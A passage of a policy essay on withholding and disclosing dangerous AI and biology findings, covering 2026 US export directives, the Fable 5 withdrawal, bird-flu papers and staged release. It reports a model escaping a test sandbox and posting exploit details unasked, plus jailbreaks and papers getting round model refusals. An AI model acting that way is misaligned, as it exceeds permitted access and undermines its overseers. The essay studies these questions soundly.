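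European officials should learn more about capabilities before release. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model reaches the computing threshold, or after it knows that the model will. From that notice, officials learn that a large model exists but little about what it can do. Signatories to the Code also give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report on the model's capabilities and the results of its risk assessment. The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market, so it may arrive too late to give defenders much warning. It is unclear whether the rules cover a model that never goes on the market. The Act's duties fall on providers who place models on the market, but one of its recitals (explanatory passages that don't create duties) suggests that models with systemic risk should always be subject to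 the relevant rules.

### Which employees have protection

SB 53 partly fills the gap in whistleblower protection that O'Brien and colleagues found in 2024. A frontier developer may not use a contract, including a non-disclosure agreement, to stop a "covered employee" from reporting a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, and may not punish the employee for reporting it. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, but does not have to prove it.

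If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who reported monthly updates on what the company has done. Directors and officers see the reports every quarter, except those accused in them.

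The whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of the lab's testing team would probably qualify, but an engineer who comes across the result while fixing a server would probably not, and would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Covered employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a superior or covered colleague who can investigate. The list doesn't include journalists, so someone who thinks the agencies have ignored a warning takes a larger legal risk by going to the press.

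Illinois protects the same group and adds its emergency management agency to the list of bodies that can receive reports. New York's act has no whistleblower section, so staff there rely on the state's general employment law. In Europe, the AI Act relies on a 2019 directive that protects people who report breaches of EU law. The directive can protect someone who goes public, for instance when earlier reports led to no suitable action or the public is in imminent danger. It offers less protection to a researcher whose employer has found a frightening capability but broken no rule.

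### Federal policy from compulsory reports to voluntary review

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies that used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model to give the Commerce Department information about the training, their protection of the weights and the results of adversarial tests for dangerous abilities. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower. The duty applied even if the company had not released the model and no one had been harmed.

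President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and AGORA's entry, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, now lists it as defunct. Defenders probably lost little immediate warning, since the Bureau of Industry and Security had passed on few of the reports. But the repeal removed the legal basis that a better-staffed office could have built on.

On 2 June 2026, the White House issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary review. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials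 to choose the trusted partners who will use it early.

The order places the 30 days before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", which is earlier than the review before public release that some news reports described. If the lab took part, officials could have its flaw-finding model for a month before the browser's maker got it. The order doesn't prohibit the lab from reporting individual flaws to the maker during that month.

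The order also required the Treasury to form a clearing house with the NSA and CISA within 30 days. Its job is to coordinate the search for software flaws, check the findings and set priorities for patches. The clearing house resembles the coordinator O'Brien and colleagues proposed, except that it handles software flaws rather than reports of what a model can do. Companies join voluntarily. If the clearing house works, it could help most with the backlog of unpatched flaws.

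It was unclear from the start how voluntary the review would be. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance of models. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* reports that officials had earlier considered a 90-day review. It adds that developers may find the review close to compulsory in practice, because staying out could bring national security scrutiny and damage their reputation. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) likewise describes the order as voluntary "in form". Ten days after the president signed the order, the government showed that it could compel a lab by other means.

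### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 but offered Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, only to trusted organisations. On 12 June the company received an export control directive, which Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) traced to the Commerce Department. The directive ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including its own employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the directive gave no specific details of the security concern.

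Export law can apply inside the country because it treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export. Anthropic could not separate citizens from other users, so it shut off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls that might force AI companies to check their users' nationality.

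The directive did not formally contradict the June executive order. The order's disclaimer states only that its section on frontier models creates no licensing power, and export controls rest on separate legislation. For a lab, licensing and export controls differ little if either can take its product off the market, though an export directive gives much less notice.

The jailbreak that Amazon had reported to officials prompted the government's action. The security expert Alex Stamos said almost nobody in his industry believed the action had "any factual basis", according to an Associated Press story published by WPXI. Stamos had read an analysis of Amazon's research and argued that Fable posed no risk beyond those that public models already posed. He works for an AI security company, and the government may have had unpublished evidence, though nobody outside could check.

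The restrictions were lifted in stages. On 26 June Anthropic announced that it could again provide Mythos 5 to some trusted US organisations. On 30 June it announced that the government had lifted the restrictions on Fable 5, and the model returned worldwide the next day. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Anthropic had worked with officials on a system to detect and block jailbreak attempts. The company also asked for a shared industry framework for judging how serious a jailbreak is.

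Anthropic made new commitments when it returned to the market. According to the Center for AI Safety, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, collaborate on future releases and notify the government of malicious activity. The commitment to notify is a duty to disclose, but it comes from an agreement between Anthropic and the Commerce Department, and no statute applies it to Anthropic's rivals. Lutnick also announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of no preclearance.

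### GPT-5.6 and approval customer by customer

While Fable 5 was still offline, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model. OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it offered GPT-5.6 to what it called a small group of trusted partners. Gold reports in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* that Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The Associated Press also said the administration had approved the partners. A Reuters story in TechCentral says that the partners were vetted and that the authorities received their details. It does not say who vetted them, but it quotes Altman as disliking the idea of "the government picking the customers".

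OpenAI had not concluded that its own policy required such a narrow release. It said that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of three versions, was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks. It also said the model did not cross its risk threshold, but acknowledged that the model might pose unforeseen risks when combined with other tools. Gold's source said that both OpenAI and the administration considered the model about equal to Mythos.

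Officials argue that early access lets them find threats, from cyberattacks to military misuse, before a model is in wide use. This is a good argument for testing, and Altman accepted it, writing that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea". To justify approving customers, officials must also show that they can judge some of them better than the lab can, which is probably true in some cases. An intelligence agency may know that a security firm has ties to a hostile state, or that a spy works there, when the lab's account checks show nothing wrong. The lab also earns money from every customer it admits. Officials can widen access later, but they can't recover exploits that a bad customer has already saved.

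OpenAI objected that this kind of process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI has a commercial interest in selling access, but its point about defenders does not depend on that interest. Much of the software that American hospitals and banks rely on has maintainers in other countries. A list of approved customers tends to favour large firms that officials already know, and is unlikely to include a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program. These exclusions matter more the longer access stays limited. OpenAI said it expected to widen access within weeks.

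The other complaint was that the rules were unclear. The review under the June order did not yet exist, and Gold reported that companies were unsure who was in charge, since the request to OpenAI came from the White House and the order to Anthropic came from the Commerce Department. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that supports AI safety, told her that the government was entitled to recall dangerous products, but he called its approach to Fable "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

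Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat companies alike. OpenAI received a request before its release, while Anthropic received an order after its own. One innocent explanation is that someone had already found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's model, which was on public sale. But Anthropic was also suing the administration at the time. The Pentagon had designated it a national security risk after it raised concerns about the use of AI in war, and Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Claude. The public record does not establish whether the dispute influenced the order.

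Most of these objections apply to how officials approved customers, not to the security case itself. The government could publish its criteria, answer within a fixed number of days, give rejected customers whatever reasons it safely can, and let someone other than the deciding official hear appeals. It could also veto only particular customers, on the basis of intelligence, and leave the lab to vet the rest. That would keep the government's main advantage, its knowledge of spies and hostile states, without making a hospital wait for official approval. It would not satisfy an official who believes the lab's safeguards will fail whoever the customer is, but the remedy then is to delay the model for everyone.

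OpenAI and Anthropic both asked for a more predictable process. According to a Financial Times report that the Center for AI Safety summarised, the White House was speeding up work on one by early July and expected the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI testing body, to play a crucial role in setting the standards.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". These commitments concern how a company supervises itself. An auditor might well notice that a lab had kept a dangerous capability secret, but the press accounts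 mention no duty to tell the government or defenders about it.

A signatory could still face legal consequences for what it says about the accord. SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. If a large developer falsely told the public that it had put the accord's controls in place, California's attorney general might be able to seek a penalty. The attorney general would probably have no case against a developer that admitted it had dropped the controls, provided its published safety policy didn't require them.

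## When researchers should withhold what they have found

The state laws let a developer remove material from its public report when it thinks public safety requires it, but they provide no method for deciding what to remove. A university researcher who studies attacks faces the same choice before submitting a paper to a journal. Experience in biology suggests that researchers can often publish a finding while withholding a small part of it. Choosing the right part is harder, and getting it only to the people who need it is harder still.

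### Ideas, data and recipes

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines information hazards to include the risk from true information that has not yet spread but might. The paper aims to list the ways such information can cause harm or enable someone to cause it, but does not weigh those harms against the benefits of knowledge. Calling a result an information hazard therefore doesn't settle whether to publish it.

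An idea hazard is the danger posed by a general idea, even without details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Showing that something is possible can also help others, as the first announcement of a flaw-finding model would. A data hazard is the danger posed by specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.

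Bostrom also counts a weapon's blueprint as data, but for decisions about disclosure it helps to treat recipes, the instructions for producing something dangerous, as a separate category. For the lab with the flaw-finding model, the idea is that a model can find and exploit browser flaws unaided. The data are the flaws and the working exploits, which lose most of their value to attackers once users install the patches. The recipe is the training method, which someone could still use to build a model that finds new flaws. The lab could reasonably publish the exploits after a few months and keep the training method private for years.

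Drawing attention to information can be hazardous even when it is already public. An attacker has many ways to do harm and has to work out which are most promising, so a defender who publishes a list of the worst weaknesses does some of that work for him. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. Clumsy secrecy can also draw attention, because an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

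### When publication helps defenders more

In 2019 several teams published AI text generators and defended doing so with arguments from computer security. They said that attackers would build their own generators anyway and that defenders needed to study the threat. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) accepted that such arguments often work for software flaws and asked what would have to be true for them to work in other fields.

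Publication helps attackers little if they cannot use the knowledge, or if they would have discovered it themselves or obtained it from each other. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls into this zone depends on what the researcher publishes. A new insight helps skilled groups that were close to finding it, code helps less skilled ones, and trained weights help people who cannot afford the training. A lab worried about ordinary criminals should therefore be more careful with code and weights than with the paper that describes them.

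Researchers often justify publishing by saying that another group will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe advise them to disregard this and ask which policy they would want the whole field to follow. Otherwise everyone can use the same excuse and nobody holds anything back. Their advice makes sense for a field setting its norms, but it is less useful to an author who knows that a rival's paper comes out next week. One author can also undo everyone else's restraint by publishing, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

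Publication helps defenders only if they didn't already know about the problem, someone will work on a remedy, and a remedy exists and can spread at a bearable cost. Software flaws often meet these conditions. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many users receive it automatically. A weakness in master-key locks that a researcher published in 2003 was harder to fix. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, one building at a time, and locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible.

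Publication can be more dangerous in biology. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and HIV still has no vaccine, so a paper that explains how to make a dangerous virus may give defenders nothing they can use for years. Knowledge of an attack also doesn't always help with defence. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a uranium centrifuge, whose design does not help anyone build a better bunker.

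Software has faster remedies than biology but far more potential attackers. Happe and colleagues note that a biological laboratory is expensive to set up, which limits abuse, while an off-the-shelf language model costs little to use for hacking and almost nothing to copy. They conclude that even a minor technical improvement with no scientific novelty is alarming if it makes attacks cheaper. Software remedies may also have become slower relative to the number of flaws, judging by the backlog of Anthropic's reports to open-source projects.

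Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that AI publications would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than disclosures of software flaws do. One reason is that AI misuse tends to exploit social habits. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and nobody can patch the habit of trusting a familiar voice as they would patch software. Detection is only a partial defence. The team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news, built a detector for its output, but articles that got past it were harder to catch afterwards unless the team retrained the detector on many of them.

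A model that finds software flaws falls somewhere between these examples, because defenders can patch the flaws it finds but can't remove its ability to find more. Shevlane and Dafoe's account also covers only security, leaving out economic growth, scientific progress and public oversight of research. Those benefits might make a publication worthwhile even if it helps attackers slightly more than defenders.

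### The bird flu papers of 2011–12

In autumn 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert committee that advises the US government, reviewed two unpublished papers on H5N1 bird flu. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin had each produced mutations that let the virus spread through the air between ferrets, a common model for humans in flu research. Until then nobody had known whether H5N1 could adapt this way, so health officials had good reason to want the result.

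In December the board recommended that the journals print the studies' general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments, according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*. Selected scientists would still have received the full papers, as National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* explains. A member of Fouchier's group said the group disagreed but "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper, according to a story cited in CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*.

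Three months later the board reversed its advice. The researchers had presented more data at a World Health Organization meeting and rewritten their papers, and the board had received a classified security briefing. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific corrections.

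The majority thought the revised papers did not enable anyone to cause harm in the near term, because the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought that knowing the mutations could improve surveillance of wild viruses and the choice of vaccine strains. They feared that other countries might stop cooperating on flu if the United States withheld useful health information. The minority read Fouchier's data differently and believed the modified virus might be as lethal as its parent. They added that existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus in real time, so knowing the mutations would do little to improve defenses in the near term.

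The two sides were therefore arguing over the questions that Shevlane and Dafoe later set out, and the answers were mixed. Both groups had used well-known techniques, which suggests that other expert virologists could have repeated the work without the papers. But few attackers are expert virologists, and the missing details might have mattered a great deal to those with less skill.

The vote is weaker evidence for openness than it looks, because the board's preferred option may not have been available. CTV News reported that US export-control law applies once information is withheld for security reasons, and would have prevented the redacted data from being shared with the scientists who needed it. One board member said afterwards that the board would have preferred to keep its original recommendation. Both the majority and the minority called for a way to give sensitive results to people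 with a legitimate need for them.

The government accepted the advice. In April, the director of the National Institutes of Health, which had funded both studies, announced that he and the health secretary agreed to full publication (Collins, 2012, *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*). Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government, which granted it on 27 April, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012). The journal Science published his paper in June. A Dutch court later upheld the licence requirement, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. An appeal court then annulled that ruling on procedural grounds, according to The Trench, a site on biological and chemical weapons. This left it unclear whether a government may require a licence for a scientific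 paper.

NSABB also concluded that reviewers should identify dual-use problems early in a project, not when the manuscript is finished. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* noted that the day before the board announced its reversal, the US launched a policy requiring federal agencies to routinely review research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. In July 2026 the government banned federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research, experiments that could make a biological agent more harmful in specified ways. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* adds that the ban covers any biological agent, not only those on a list.

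In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson interprets the ban as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. He welcomes the policy, and writes for Biosafety Now, a group that campaigns against such work. He says the policy mostly leaves purely computational research alone unless it involves a foreign entity of concern.

Early review would be harder for an AI lab to copy. A virologist who sets out to change how a virus spreads knows roughly what the experiment might produce, but a lab that trains a model to write code may discover only afterwards that the model can also break into a browser. The lab can still decide in advance which capabilities to test for during training and what to do if the model has them.

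### Toxic molecules and DNA screening

A chemistry case from 2022 involved no advisory board. Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, were preparing a talk on the misuse of their technology for a conference in Switzerland. Their drug-discovery model normally avoided toxic molecules, but they had it search for them instead. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022), in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, reported that in under six hours the model proposed 40,000 molecules that met their criteria, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic than VX.

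"Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery" reported that a model built to find drugs could also design toxic molecules. The researchers chose to describe their method in general terms and withhold the new structures. They did not make any of the molecules or check whether anyone could. The paper then became a standard example in debates about AI and chemical weapons.

Withholding the structures probably gave limited protection. The authors acknowledged that someone with similar software and public data could repeat the exercise, so disclosing the idea did much of the damage that publication could do. Turning a predicted molecule into a weapon is still hard, though, because making it takes skill and often chemicals that governments control. Defenders could do little about any particular molecule. Other developers of such models were best able to act on the warning, and the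 authors suggested that these developers offer their models through a monitored service instead of giving them away.

The next case involved biology but worked more like a software flaw. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has requested a dangerous sequence. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025), led by a team at Microsoft, used AI to redesign toxins and other proteins of concern on a computer, and the screening tools missed many of the redesigned versions. The researchers told the tools' makers and worked with them on patches before publishing in Science. On average, the patched tools caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work, so some would still get through.

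The paper describes the weakness, the general method and the results of the repair. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, holds the sensitive data and code. It sorts the material into tiers by hazard and checks who applicants are and why they want it. Science accepted this arrangement in place of full publication. In effect, the researchers and the journal gave one paper the kind of controlled access that NSABB had asked for 13 years earlier.

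Coordinated disclosure suited this case because only a few organisations had to act, and they could send a fix to their customers as a browser maker would. The fix does nothing about DNA companies that never screen their orders. How quickly a biological risk can be fixed depends on where the weakness is, and here it was in software. The bird flu researchers had nobody to notify in this way, because no company could issue a patch against a new flu virus.

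### What authors of hacking agents hold back

Computer security researchers now often have to decide whether to withhold what they have found, because many of them build AI agents that break into computers. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) examined 54 papers that each introduced such an agent. The agents look for weaknesses, exploit them and try to gain further access, usually in a test environment. Anyone who obtains one can direct it at a target that never agreed to be tested.

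Happe and Cito found that 31 of the 54 papers mentioned dual use, but only 8 reported a specific countermeasure. A paper counted if it reported a flaw or a way around a model's safeguards to the company concerned, limited access to the agent for security reasons, or advised defenders on dealing with AI attackers in particular. Happe and Cito's table gives a total of 17 when papers with only generic security advice are included, but its rows add up to 18, which matches the 33% in the table.

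Half of the papers (27 of 54) released something an attacker could use. Of these, 21 released code and 6 printed the prompts that drive the agent. Only 4 papers said that they withheld code or restricted access for security reasons, and the other 23 did not mention availability. Of the 27 papers that released code or prompts, 19 mentioned dual use, compared with 12 of the other 27. Most researchers who release such material are evidently aware of the danger. They may feel a greater need to discuss it, or they may think that a paragraph on ethics is enough.

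Forty-nine papers described protections for the experiment itself, such as an isolated network or a human who approves each step. These prevent accidents in the laboratory, but a criminal with the code can remove them. Nine papers reported getting round a model's refusals, and none said that the researchers had told the model's maker how they did it. Three papers reported that the researchers had warned model makers about dangerous abilities seen in their experiments.

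Happe and Cito collected the papers by searching Scopus, a database of scholarly publications, and keeping 35 of 215 results. They then added 19 of the 186 later papers that cited two early works on hacking agents. They excluded benchmarks, tools that only generate exploits, and industry reports. Happe rated each paper on 11 aspects of ethics and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models rated the papers separately with the same instructions, and Happe and Cito reviewed every disagreement.

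The survey measures what authors wrote, which may differ from what they did. Someone who kept code private out of caution but never said so isn't counted among the 8, and even a brief mention of dual use was enough to count among the 31. Happe and Cito also wrote one of the two early works they started from, so they were partly rating their own research. Only one of the 54 papers found a new vulnerability. The rest mostly automated known attacks, and generic advice, such as closing unused entry points, is more useful against those than it sounds. But even on the most generous reading, about two thirds of the papers gave defenders and model makers nothing.

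Six leading security conferences included ethics requirements in their 2026 calls for papers, and all reserve the right to reject authors who ignore them. USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy require a section on ethics, which only 20 of the 54 surveyed papers had. USENIX also asks authors to weigh harms against benefits, explain why they went ahead, and either reduce each harm or list it as unresolved. Two of the other conferences give only a sentence or two of guidance. Most of the surveyed papers came out before these rules, so the survey cannot show whether the rules work.

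Happe and Cito expect authors to satisfy most of the rules by writing more about the danger without doing more to reduce it. They recommend that conferences ask directly about the conditions of release and advice for defenders. Happe and colleagues go further and suggest review boards, modeled on those in biology, to judge how easily a security model could spread before its makers publish it. A model that could sabotage critical infrastructure on its own would then stay in an isolated test environment. A board could do this for a university, but a company would have to agree to be bound by its decisions.

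### A ladder of partial disclosure

Researchers who withhold a finding must still decide how much to withhold, from whom and for how long. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes four levels. Navaie wrote them for research presented as making AI safer, but they also fit dual-use findings. The right-hand column applies them to the lab with the flaw-finding model.

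| Level | What the researchers release | What the lab might put there |
|---|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data, tests and overall results | The number and types of flaws the model found |
| L1, public with redactions | The same material without dangerous prompts, weights or attack details, and a record of the reasons | The test design without the working exploits |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material for vetted outsiders who agree to terms | Exploits, for outside testers who check the lab's claims |
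| L3, delayed release | The existence of the material and the reason for the delay now; the material itself once the risk falls | Details of each flaw after users install the patch |

The levels separate the evidence for a claim from the means of reproducing a capability. Navaie compares this with the practice of drug companies, which keep their synthesis routes secret but publish trial protocols and data on side effects. A lab could likewise let outsiders confirm that its model finds flaws without telling them how to train a similar model.

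His rules for deciding who may withhold are more demanding than the ladder. The lead researcher would sit on a committee with an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert. The committee would have to record who might misuse the material, how likely and how serious the harm would be, whether redaction or controlled access would be enough, which level it chose, and when it would review the decision. If any item is missing, the committee should not approve the restriction. Members would sign a public log entry, and anyone could challenge the decision before a second committee with at least half new members.

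Named members and a review date would make it harder to keep something secret out of habit. However, a company's own safety team can replace the outside expert when the relevant knowledge is proprietary, which is when the company's commercial interest in secrecy is strongest. Claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk would still need a named outside reviewer.

The public log can also create what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Navaie holds that a lab can disclose that a restriction exists, and the basic reason for it, without defeating the restriction. That is often true, but rivals and attackers would learn where to look from an entry reading "new training method for finding browser flaws, withheld until 2028". A lab could use vaguer wording, but that would make the entry harder to check. L3 also relies on the risk falling one day. Details of a patched flaw become safer with time,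 but the recipe for a dangerous pathogen may not, and such material would have to stay at L2 indefinitely. Navaie has tried out his scoring system for research on eight published papers, but the committees have no track record yet.

### The case for publishing

The case for openness is stronger than the examples so far suggest, because its benefits are spread over many people and easy to overlook. One benefit is that other researchers can check a published result. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. He was the only rater, and the sample is too small for a precise estimate, but the finding gives some reason to doubt claims that nobody outside the original team has tested. The same doubt applies when a lab calls its model too dangerous to release but publishes no evidence.

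Publication also reaches defenders who would not be on any list of recipients. The virologist Vincent Racaniello, in a piece by Zimmer (2011), argued for printing the bird flu work in full because unknown scientists with a fresh view of a problem often do the best experiments. NSABB's majority made the related point that health officials in countries where the virus circulates would need the results most. The same argument applies to volunteers who maintain vulnerable software.

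Openness also lets outsiders hold institutions to account. Shevlane and Dafoe, who favour more caution in AI, acknowledge that publication shows outsiders which projects labs are pursuing, and that the public needs this information to judge whether the labs behave ethically. Restrictions also tend to cover more than their drafters intend. In 2013 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added intrusion software to their export-control list. According to Happe and colleagues, researchers and major software companies objected that the change would hinder ordinary work such as reporting flaws across borders. The United States declined to adopt the rule as first written, and the members later narrowed it.

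These arguments support a presumption in favour of publishing, which NSABB adopted. It would restrict research only if someone could directly misuse it to create a significant near-term risk, or if the possible harm were so great that no benefit could justify it. The arguments are much weaker for working exploits and dangerous sequences. Science needs replication, but a few vetted teams can do that, as the DNA-screening study allows. The public rarely needs the attack itself to scrutinise the lab.

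The most serious objection to withholding is that labs can use safety as a cover for commercial secrecy. Bostrom's list of information hazards includes the risk that a competitor will learn a company's secrets, so a lab can truthfully call its training method an information hazard even when publishing it would probably harm only the lab's market share. Navaie worries that safety exceptions could turn into "selective opacity", in which a lab publishes what suits it and describes the rest as too dangerous.

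In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with seven current and former research scientists, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. Some papers on generative AI that the company considered "strategic" had to wait six months. Former researchers said it was most reluctant to release work that competitors could exploit or that made its Gemini models look bad beside rival systems. Google DeepMind replied that it was updating its policies while preserving its teams' ability to publish.

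By this account, Google DeepMind was protecting its products, and the researchers did not say it used safety as an excuse. The report supports the claim that commercial pressure makes labs publish less, but it doesn't show that they disguise this as caution. Its closest evidence for that is disputed. One person said the company had blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might look hostile. Someone close to Google DeepMind denied that it blocked such papers and said it published them after giving the affected company time to fix the weaknesses. The sources were anonymous, and outsiders could not see the papers.

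Some of the reported reasons would fail Navaie's test immediately. A comparison in which Gemini does worse than a rival gives an attacker very little, so a committee would struggle to name a plausible misuse. A new training technique is harder to judge because it could help a competitor and an attacker equally, and the lab can honestly cite both risks. A fixed six-month delay does not help distinguish commercial motives from safety ones, since it ends whether or not anyone has fixed the problem. If the lab with the flaw-finding model says it is withholding its method for safety, it should be willing to show the method to an outside reviewer with no stake in its sales.

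## Staged and restricted release

A lab that keeps its training method private still has to decide who may use the model. It has four main options short of a full public launch: release weaker versions first, let people query the model without giving them its weights, approve users one by one, or delay the whole release. People often group these together as "withholding".

In 2022 Toby Shevlane, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on whether publication helps attackers or defenders more, proposed "structured access". Under this approach, the developer keeps the system on its own computers and controls how outsiders interact with it, instead of publishing the system or hiding it. In 2023 Irene Solaiman, who had worked on the release of GPT-2 at OpenAI, described a gradient of release that runs from systems nobody outside the developer can use to systems anyone can download in full, with staged releases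 and online services in between.

| Practice | Risk it reduces | Risk that remains | Can the lab reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker versions first | Unexpected misuse of the strongest version | Misuse of the weaker versions; copies of the strongest that others build meanwhile | It can stop before the next step, but can't recall weights it has published |
| Queries without weights (structured access) | Unmonitored use; removal of the safeguards | Jailbreaks; theft of the weights | Yes, for future use |
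| Approval of each user (restricted access) | Misuse by strangers | Misuse by approved users or thieves of their accounts; harm the model does unasked | Yes, for future use |
| Delay | Misuse by anyone outside the lab | Theft; harm from internal use; a rival's release | Yes, but defenders can't get the lost time back |

Releasing weaker versions first works best when the danger grows gradually, so that each version gives some warning about the next. The lab with the flaw-finding model might get no warning. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that its Opus 4.6 model was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that by April the company had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that did both well.

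Vetting users doesn't prevent accidents caused by the model itself, which could happen even to an approved customer with good intentions. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* reports that researchers at Anthropic asked an early version of Mythos Preview to try to break out of an isolated test environment and send a message to their colleague Sam Bowman. The model succeeded, then posted details of its exploit on public websites without being asked.

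### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that continues any text a user gives it. It published a small version with 124 million parameters and held back the full version, which had 1.5 billion. The full model could write fake news so convincingly that OpenAI feared misuse, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. In May, OpenAI released a version with 355 million parameters and adopted a plan of staged release. It published a version with 774 million parameters in August and the full model in November. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, described the plan as a prototype for responsible norms.

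In August 2019, before OpenAI had finished its staged release, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model the same size as the one OpenAI was still withholding. They had trained it with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. From then on, anyone who wanted a text generator that large could download one without waiting for OpenAI.

OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Survey respondents had found the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter version. Researchers working with OpenAI had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but the company thought the detector too unreliable to use alone.

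Critics called the delay needless. Chip Huyen, an engineer then at Nvidia, said a staged release was not particularly useful because others could replicate the work so easily, though she thought it might set a useful precedent. The lack of reported misuse supports the critics less than it seems to, because OpenAI could count only misuse somebody noticed, and most of the months it observed came before the full model was available. The replication is better evidence, because it suggests that staging gained about six months at most, and there is no patch for fake news that defenders could have finished in that time.

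Others dismissed the announcement as a publicity stunt. OpenAI had no commercial product to promote in 2019, but the attention may have helped it recruit staff and raise money. Its actions fit its stated reasons reasonably well, since it released larger versions as the evidence came in and eventually released the full model. But it offered little evidence of danger at the start, so sceptics could not tell whether it was being cautious or seeking publicity.

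Most labs did not copy the staged release. OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, through an online service, a form of structured access. The usual approach became testing before launch and safeguards afterward, although Meta published the weights of its Llama models.

### The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview

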